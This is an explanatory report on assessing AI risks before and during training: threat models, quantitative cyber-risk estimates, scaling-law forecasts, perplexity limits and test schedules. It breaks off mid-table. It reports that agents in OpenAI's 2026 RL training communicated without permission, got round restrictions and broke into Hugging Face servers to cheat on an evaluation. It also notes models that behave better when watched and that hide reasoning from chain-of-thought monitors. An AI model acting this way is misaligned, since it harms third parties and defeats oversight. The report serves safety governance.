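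Profiling attackers matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because once the weights are public, attackers can train away the model's refusals and work in private for as long as they like. In the hospital example, customer vetting and the filter no longer count, so the estimate returns to at least 0.9 attacks a year. It falls only if the model never had the ability or the hospitals improve their defences. A profile that assumes the attacker has only two weeks would also underestimate the threat, because the weights will still be available years later. Yet Zhang found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had published very little about the attackers they have in mind.

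### How researchers estimate real risks

This kind of calculation comes from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that the method suits machines whose possible failures engineers can list in advance, and that nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and reports no consensus on the best way to model AI risks.

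One of the most detailed attempts comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each attack they calculate

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

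They first estimate these terms for a world without useful AI, using police reports, case studies and data from security companies. They divide each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do, and multiply the steps' chances of success. Each is the chance of success once the attacker has completed the step before, as in the hospital table. They skip the expert estimates for any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time, because AI can hardly improve it.

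The next stage links these terms to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. SaferAI used Cybench, with 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 flaws from real software. Experts look at tasks of increasing difficulty and, for a given task, consider a model that can solve everything up to it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how they then estimate the likelihood that attackers with that model would complete a given step. A developer can then use a new model's benchmark score to look up the estimated risk.

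Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten terms for a ransomware attack on a small company at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Producing so many estimates took so much work that, for the other eight attacks, the researchers relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

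With AI at its October 2025 level, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason given in the language model's output was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers suspect that part of the fall came from the model's estimates often having narrower ranges than the original data. The narrower ranges left out some of the very costly outcomes, which lowered the average.

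For the one attack that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. A few very high estimates raised the human average so much that it lay outside the middle half of the results. Some answers were odd, such as one expert's estimate that a term would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure.

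Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and two omissions are further reasons for caution when using them at a gate. The calculation leaves out the developer's safeguards, because determined attackers could usually get past them at the time, so it treats everything the AI model is capable of as available to attackers. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gains full access, which is the term a developer most needs when deciding whether to release a model. The calculation also leaves out any improvement in the victims' defences.

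### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics object that a figure such as 0.9 attacks a year looks like a measurement but is the product of several guesses. A committee might treat 0.39 as safe and 0.41 as unsafe, although the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Someone who wanted a release to go ahead could also adjust a few inputs until the result fell below the threshold.

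Murray, Barrett and colleagues reply that estimates in words hide the same guesses and make them harder to check. Almost any outcome would fit a developer's prediction that a model will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If the developer predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's figures show no change, somebody can go back and find the mistake. Experts can also see exactly where they disagree when they use numbers. As a compromise, analysts can use broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten, which would put 0.39 and 0.41 in the same band.

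The reply works well for ransomware, because attacks are frequent and people count them, but less well for rare catastrophes. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% in the baseline case and 1.5% if language models reached several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Those risks correspond to one such epidemic about every 330 years and about every 67 years, so nobody could check the estimates by waiting.

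Researchers can still check some of the steps. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models helped people with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the institute compared the trial's results with earlier predictions. The "superforecasters", generalists with strong records at prediction, were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their estimates of the epidemic risk, and their answers moved closer together. Agreement alone does not show that the new estimates are right, but the trial gave participants a reason to change their minds.

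The participants also predicted that if a future trial found that models made people five times as successful in the laboratory, the risk of an outbreak would only double. They may have thought that many attackers would not need this help, or that success in a supervised trial would not fully carry over to a real attempt. By their estimate, a gate that assumed risk rises in proportion to laboratory success would overstate the danger.

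*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly points out that companies' biology tests do not show how much a worrying result would add to the overall risk. Evidence for the steps was also thin in 2024, when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found existing studies to be at an early stage and often speculative, and judged that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Evidence has since accumulated. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial of one of the steps, knowledge, in which novices with access to several language models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search.

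For now, these estimates are probably more useful for comparing threats and finding bottlenecks than for setting an exact pass mark. A developer that uses an estimate at a gate should publish its range and say which inputs would change the decision.

### Which threats matter at each stage?

The hospital attack is mainly a concern for the gate before release, because outsiders cannot use the model until it is released. Other threats arise earlier and need different checks.

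| Stage | Who or what acts | How harm could happen | What to check at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An outside thief or a dishonest employee | They copy the weights and run the model without the developer's filters | Whether security would stop a thief with the skills and money in the threat model |
| Training and testing | The model | It gets round its network limits while pursuing a task and breaks into another organisation's systems | Whether strong models can break out of the isolation, and how fast staff can stop a job |
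| Internal use | The model | It alters code or test results that staff rely on when they build the next model | How often it tampers with work in realistic trials, and whether monitors notice |
| Internal use | An employee | They use a model with few restrictions to commit fraud or prepare an attack | Who has access, and whether anyone reviews how they use it |
| Release through a service | Outside customers | They use the model to get past the bottleneck in an attack | How much the model helps at that step, and how often testers get past the filter |
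| Publication of the weights | Anyone with suitable computers | They remove the safety training and use the model in private | How much the model helps after testers have removed its safeguards |

To model the threat of theft, developers can use five levels of attacker from RAND, an American research organisation. In Zhang's summary, these range from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. The second level is one person with good security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend.

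A developer has to consider both who could steal a model and who would want to use it, because they may be different people. Zhang quotes Google DeepMind's view that the groups who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing a model secured at the third RAND level. This supports somewhat lighter security for that threat, although a more skilled thief could sell or leak the weights to such a group.

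The calculation is harder when the model is the actor. Analysts can estimate how many criminal groups attack hospitals, but for a model they need to count opportunities, such as the number of tasks in which it has network access. If a model tried to get past its restrictions once in a million tasks, and a training run contained 50 million tasks, it would try about 50 times. Its skill and the strength of the barriers would determine how many attempts succeeded. The model might make these attempts to complete its task more easily, without any intent to cause harm.

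Developers have few past cases from which to estimate these rates, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that there is no established method for assessing autonomous behaviour. The escapes at OpenAI in 2026 provide some evidence, but a developer cannot assume that its next model will fail in the same way. So it makes sense to rely more on barriers that would work regardless of why a model tests them.

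### What impact analysis adds

A threat model describes one route to one harm, whereas impact analysis starts with a planned use. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives organisations guidance on doing this analysis. They describe the system, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the setting in which people will use it and the groups it may affect. They then record the likely benefits and harms to each group and what they will do about the harms.

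Suppose the AI assistant that looks up patients' test results is tried at a hospital with 100,000 patients, of whom 5,000 speak little English. Suppose also that it misleads 20% of this group about their results and 1% of everyone else. That is 1,000 patients in the first group and 950 in the second, an overall rate just under 2%. A team that looked only at the overall rate might be satisfied, although more than half of the misled patients come from 5% of the population. Once the hospital knows this, it can give those patients an interpreter or wait to use the assistant with them until it works better.

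No attacker is involved here, so the hospital's threat model might never have included this problem. Impact analysis would also cover the receptionists who might lose their jobs and the doctors who have to answer questions from worried patients. Many such effects build up gradually, with no bottleneck where someone could interrupt them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

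The two kinds of analysis can still inform each other. In the ransomware example, the risk assessment gave every successful attack a cost of £50 million. Impact analysis might show that a city hospital could send its patients to another nearby, while patients of a remote hospital would have to travel for hours. That could persuade a developer to warn remote hospitals first about any flaws its model had found, even though this would barely change the total number of attacks.

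The results depend heavily on the planned use. If a company built a programming tool on the same model, the analysis would cover programmers and the users of their software instead of patients and receptionists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk standards generally begin with a system's intended use, which is hard to define for a model that can do so many things. Its capabilities also change with the prompt, its tools and the systems connected to it. The paper finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

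A model developer with no particular customers in mind can therefore do only a broad impact analysis. It might identify groups that nearly every use would affect, such as people whose language is rare in the training data. The hospital has to do the detailed analysis, because it knows its patients and what the assistant will replace. It would have to revisit that analysis if it later allowed the assistant to book appointments or change prescriptions.

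## What can be assessed before training starts?

Before training begins, a developer can examine its plan, its computing cluster and its previous model. The new model does not exist yet, so the developer can only forecast its abilities and its dispositions, meaning how it will tend to behave. One such disposition is whether it will get round a restriction to finish a task.

| Item | What the developer can find out in advance | What it still has to forecast |
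|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which documents it contains, and whether staff have filtered out material such as instructions for growing dangerous viruses | How much of a dangerous skill the model will pick up from the rest |
| Scale | The number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation | How capable the finished model will be |
| Security of the cluster | Whether skilled testers can get to the place where the weights will be | How much effort thieves will think the weights are worth |
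| Planned tools | What the model will be able to reach during RL, such as a command line or the internet | How skilfully it will use them |
| Safeguards | Whether filters and monitors exist, and how well they work on the previous model | How well they will work on the new one |

A developer can find out before training whether its cluster would keep out a lone thief with $10,000. Whether that is enough security depends on how dangerous the finished model would be if stolen, which the developer can only forecast.

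The scale of a training run is the easiest thing to measure and a rough guide to the model's ability. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same computation, so an operation count that indicated a very strong model a few years ago may now indicate a dangerous one.

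### How scaling laws predict loss

Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a large model will predict text, which they measure by its loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it was one quarter, the loss is 1.39. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text that it did not see in training, and lower is better.

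Loss falls in a regular way as developers add weights, data and computation. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains that on a graph with logarithmic axes the relationship is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. A simple version of the formula is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. E is a floor below which loss cannot fall, because even a perfect model could not predict every word that people write. The team finds E, A and α by training small models and fitting a curve to the results.

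Suppose the floor is 0.60, A is 0.40 and α is 0.097. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 0.8. (These figures are invented.)

| Computation (smallest run = 1) | Part above the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.320 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.856 |
| 1,000 | 0.205 | 0.805 |
| 10,000 | 0.164 | 0.764 |

The team trains only the first three models, which together take 111 units of computation, and extends the curve to the last row. This predicts roughly what loss the largest run will achieve, using about 1% of the computation that run would take. The forecast holds only if the large run follows the same training recipe as the small ones.

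### Why a good loss forecast says little about a dangerous ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may involve very little of it. For example, one token in 100,000 might concern taking control of a hospital's computer systems. If the model becomes much better at this subject, so that its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, its overall loss falls by only 0.00004, which no developer would notice.

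Long tasks are also hard to forecast because a model's overall success rate depends heavily on its reliability at each step. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore turn a nearly useless attacker into a dangerous one, and a forecaster who is wrong by a few points per step will badly misjudge when this happens.

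Even multiple-choice tests can be hard to forecast. A model might assign a probability of 40% to the right answer and 20% to each of three wrong answers, and so get the question right. A larger model might assign 45% to the right answer but 50% to one plausible wrong answer, and so get the question wrong despite having a lower loss on the right answer.

Researchers have nevertheless tried to forecast test scores from small models. In one experiment, they predicted how two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, would do on eight standard tests. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of the tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. That might be accurate enough to plan a product, but the larger error exceeds the whole effect in the hospital example, where the model raised success at the crucial third step from 2% to 6%.

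Forecasts for agents have a further weakness, because agents get much of their skill from RL, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on RL. According to IT之家, he compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

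| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with RL to reason through problems before answering, score far higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but only the third most capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

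Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Pretraining has since become important again. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. A developer planning a run in late 2026 has to forecast gains from both pretraining and reasoning, but has a reliable formula only for predicting loss.

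Forecasts of a model's dispositions have even less evidence behind them. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, larger recent models scored lower, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This trend may not mean that the next model will behave better still. Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of being tested, so the larger ones may partly be better at behaving well when observed.

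### The case for doing the risk work early

These forecasts are weak, but much of the work at a safety gate does not depend on them. Campos and colleagues propose a framework in which developers do most of the work before the final training run. By then, developers should be able to build threat models, set a risk tolerance and matching thresholds, and use scaling laws to predict which safeguards they will need. Only two tasks require the new model: measuring its abilities, and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed.

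Their main reason is to avoid delays. Suppose a developer needs four months to train a model and five to build a filter against attacks on hospitals. If it starts both at once, the filter will be ready a month after the model. If it waits for test results to show that it needs the filter, a very expensive model will sit unused for five months while competitors release theirs, and managers will be tempted to accept a weaker filter that is ready sooner.

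The developer can prepare without an exact forecast. In the hospital example, suppose the developer expects the model to raise success at the third step to between 4% and 8%. It can plan for the worst case, 8%, by building a filter that denies help in eight out of nine attempts, which would keep the risk within the same tolerance as before. The later test would show whether the filter was strong enough, or stronger than necessary.

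A developer also has more options before training. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so the main thing developers can vary is the model's capability. They can choose a smaller model, different data or fewer tools, but making any of these changes after training may mean training again.

Assessment before training is difficult because the model does not exist yet and may turn out to be dangerous in a way that nobody modelled. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, the ability to take in a large amount of text within one conversation. A model with long context can use papers that an attacker gives it, so removing those papers from the training data would not be enough to stop it from helping with a biological weapon. An analyst who had assumed that the model must learn the relevant biology in training would have to revise the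 threat model.

Staff may also treat an early assessment as finished work and resist reopening it. An assessment before training can give a developer good reason to delay training, for example if testers have just broken into the cluster, but it cannot show that the finished model will be safe to use. The developer still has to compare its forecasts with the real model, including by testing it at set intervals of computation during the run.

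### Anthropic's postponed training run

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Amodei, said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely, though he considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

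The Japanese news site マイナビニュース reports that the start moved from November 2026 to January 2027. Over several months, Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for RL, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Staff were also reviewing pretraining data and RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was gradually replacing outside software with its own.

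Nearly all of this work concerns things that people can inspect before the new model exists, such as RL environments. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment rewards a model for cheating, engineers can find and repair the fault before the model learns from it.

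Smaller research projects continued during the delay, which will make up for part of the lost time. The company also kept releasing products. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

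Anthropic says it will postpone the run again if it is not satisfied in January with its progress on safety and security. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date, will not see the run begin, and have no say in whether the work is good enough. It also claims that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October. If it did, the delay is easier to believe, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

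The delay carries a consequence that someone can impose, but outsiders would need a clearer standard to judge the decision in January. For example, Anthropic could commit to start training only after a named team of testers had tried for a month to reach the weights and failed. The independent evaluators now working inside the company could then check whether it had kept to that condition. Amodei also wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company begins to train a new frontier model.

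### Limits based on perplexity

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that a developer could apply before a run. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare their progress by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as it would be choosing between two equally likely tokens.

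Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 to show how abilities appeared as loss fell. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions came one after another.

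These levels became clear only afterwards. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation and that he did not propose it as the limit.

He proposes that companies agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. Further limits would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because AI could help produce rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than people can improve their methods of supervision.

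*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles in the post. The first is that AI should be allowed to become only so much smarter than people, with limits that society could relax over time. The second is that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

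Because scaling laws predict loss, a developer could tell in advance whether a run was likely to cross such a limit. Suppose the companies set the limit at a loss of 0.80 and the invented curve above applied. A run of 1,000 units, with a predicted loss of 0.805, could go ahead. A run of 10,000 units, with a predicted loss of 0.764, would have to wait until the developer met the monitoring milestone. A limit based on hacking ability could not work this way, because nobody can forecast that ability nearly as well.

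Pretraining also directly affects monitoring. IT之家 reports that Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads the written reasoning would then miss more.

Mint's *Explained* sets out several weaknesses that Pachocki himself admits. Companies train on different mixtures of data, test on different texts and may divide text into tokens differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 900. If its developer divides the file into 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. With longer tokens, the same file might contain only 900 tokens, and the average would be 1.00 even though the model predicted the file equally well.

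According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI takes its measurements on a fixed sample of its internal code. Outsiders cannot verify them. In *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Companies could solve part of the problem by having an independent body test all their models on the same secret text and report the loss per character.

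Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 1.00 to 0.95 would close an eighth of the remaining gap, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half of it. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits on loss would become less and less cautious.

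Perplexity's most important weakness as a safety gate is that it misses gains from reasoning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns, according to 凤凰网, that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. For instance, a company might leave the kind of code that appears in the test out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies may put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

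In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held under a limit, a year of progress would take nearly two years. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit led them to concentrate on other methods. In that case, progress would probably slow by less.

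The monitoring condition is vaguer than the measurement. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, a company could declare the condition met whenever it was ready to start its next run.

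Kaplan would combine perplexity with measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki also wants other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two disagree less than their essays might suggest. But Kaplan's additional measures all require a trained model, so at the start of a run a developer could take them only from the previous model.

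## What should be checked while a model is being trained?

Once training begins, the developer can test each checkpoint rather than rely on forecasts. The first safety frameworks tied these tests to fixed increases in computation. That works tolerably for pretraining, but in RL a model can change a great deal with little extra computation, and it can do harm between tests.

### Tests at fixed increases in computation

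OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time a model's effective compute doubled. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, each operation counts double. Anthropic's earlier policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how OpenAI's staff would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous skills, then measure those skills with and without safeguards. Fine-tuning is important partway through training, because a half-trained model may know a lot about computer security but be very bad at following instructions. Testing such a model without fine-tuning would understate the danger.

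Suppose the last model staff tested had an effective compute of 1, and a new run will reach 16. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical hacking ability that begins to appear at 4.5 and is complete once effective compute has tripled to 13.5.

| Effective compute | Twofold rule | Fourfold rule | State of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Test | No test | Absent |
| 4 | Test | Test | Absent |
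| 8 | Test | No test | Partly developed |
| 16 | Test | Test | Complete |

Staff run four tests under the twofold rule and two under the fourfold rule. With the fourfold rule, they find nothing at 4 and do not test again until the ability is complete. The twofold rule adds a test at 8, when they can see the ability half-formed and have time to prepare.

Any threefold increase includes at least one doubling point, so an ability like this cannot develop unseen between tests run at every doubling, provided the tests can detect it. If tests are run at every fourfold increase, whether they miss its development depends on where it starts. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold increase covers log 3 ÷ log 4, or 79%, of the distance between two of these tests. If the ability is equally likely to start anywhere on that scale, its development will fall entirely between tests about 21% of the time.

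*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's shorter interval for this reason. It noted that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computation, and argued that something else might change the risk within a threefold increase or less. Anthropic's schedule would not have missed in-context learning, the one measured example, because testing at every fourfold increase puts at least one test within any fivefold increase. The case for OpenAI's twofold rule therefore depends on the possibility of a faster change. The rule seems a sensible precaution if a few extra tests use few resources compared with the run.

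Both schedules also leave long gaps late in training. If the run uses one unit of effective compute a week, the twofold tests come after weeks 2, 4, 8 and 16. The developer doesn't have to test the model during the last eight weeks, when it is most capable. Under the fourfold rule, the final gap is twelve weeks. Testing also takes time, so if the week 8 tests take two weeks and training continues, the results will be for a model that is two weeks out of date. The test only works as a gate if training pauses until the results are in.

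### Why RL makes computation a poor trigger

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared three early safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It finds that they typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies less on a timetable and more on planned deployments to trigger a review.

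One reason to move away from using compute to decide when to test is that RL can make a model much more capable with relatively little compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units and RL adds 30. The total has grown 1.3-fold, so neither the twofold nor the fourfold rule requires a new test, yet the model may be far more capable, as the previous section's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed. A developer could adjust its effective compute figure to reflect what RL added, but it would have to test the model first, so the adjusted figure would not help it decide when to test.

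RL also shapes what a model tends to do, depending on which actions earn a reward. Two runs might use the same amount of computation, one with sound environments and the other with environments that reward cheating. Both models would reach every scheduled test at the same time, but the second would be much more likely to break rules.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set no capability thresholds for long-range autonomy or undermining safeguards. OpenAI set thresholds only for risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and these two did not yet meet all five criteria. It put them in a research category, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. Fifteen months later, its agents spent days pursuing answers by unauthorised means and got round the company's restrictions to do it.

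### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL training of several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident because the agents' activity had caused an outage. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the damage repaired, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

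In one of those evaluations, agents had to exploit flaws in software. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. It says its customers' data was not affected. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage.

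OpenAI had put its strongest protections at the wrong stage. OpenAI (2026) first called the research model "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it had never intended to release it. Even a strict gate before release would therefore never have applied to this model. The company had also left its deployment safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. It runs such evaluations partly to decide what safeguards a product will need, but the evaluations were themselves dangerous and had less protection than the product would have had.

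Testers cannot leave every safeguard on, because a model that refuses to write exploits will score badly on a test of writing exploits, whatever its ability. But a monitor that watches the agents and alerts staff need not lower the score. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its frontier RL runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on this evaluation. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, but even a mediocre monitor would have been more likely to catch the breach than none.

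Other safeguards are harder to classify. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But those instructions might also make the model less persistent at the task itself, which would hide some of its ability. A developer could run the test with the instructions first, and remove them only in an environment that its strongest models had already failed to escape.

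The evaluation was also badly suited to agents that rarely gave up. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but carried on because they believed the scoring system also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not, so their attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Staff could have looked for unsolvable tasks before the evaluation started and given agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks or ask for clarification.

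### Warning signs during training

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If so, some evidence of the misalignment should have been visible during training, before anyone ran the evaluation.

OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and communicated without permission. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

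A developer can make this kind of evidence part of a gate by setting a limit before the run. Suppose staff count attempts to get round restrictions in every 100,000 tasks, and find 2 in the first week, 3 in the second and 8 in the third. With a limit of 5, the run stops in the third week and can't continue until staff find out which environments are rewarding the behaviour. Without a limit, staff may treat each week's figure as a small problem to deal with later, and the count could reach 20 in the fourth week. OpenAI already counts signs of misbehaviour when it decides whether to continue a run, but a count is only useful if it covers the right behaviour and reaches the people who can stop the run.

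One team had seen the message board in May, but its observation did not reach the people who decided in July that evaluations could resume. It might have reached them in time if they had been required to check for unexplained agent activity in the model's training before restarting. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

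By mid-August, every major AI company had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Anthropic's disclosures included incidents during its own evaluations. Anthropic still maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later evidence that faulty RL environments had contributed to some of its recent incidents.

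### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped different parts of its work at different times in 2026, and news reports often ran them together as a single pause.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for jobs that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet | Staff checked each kind of job and moved it to safer systems |
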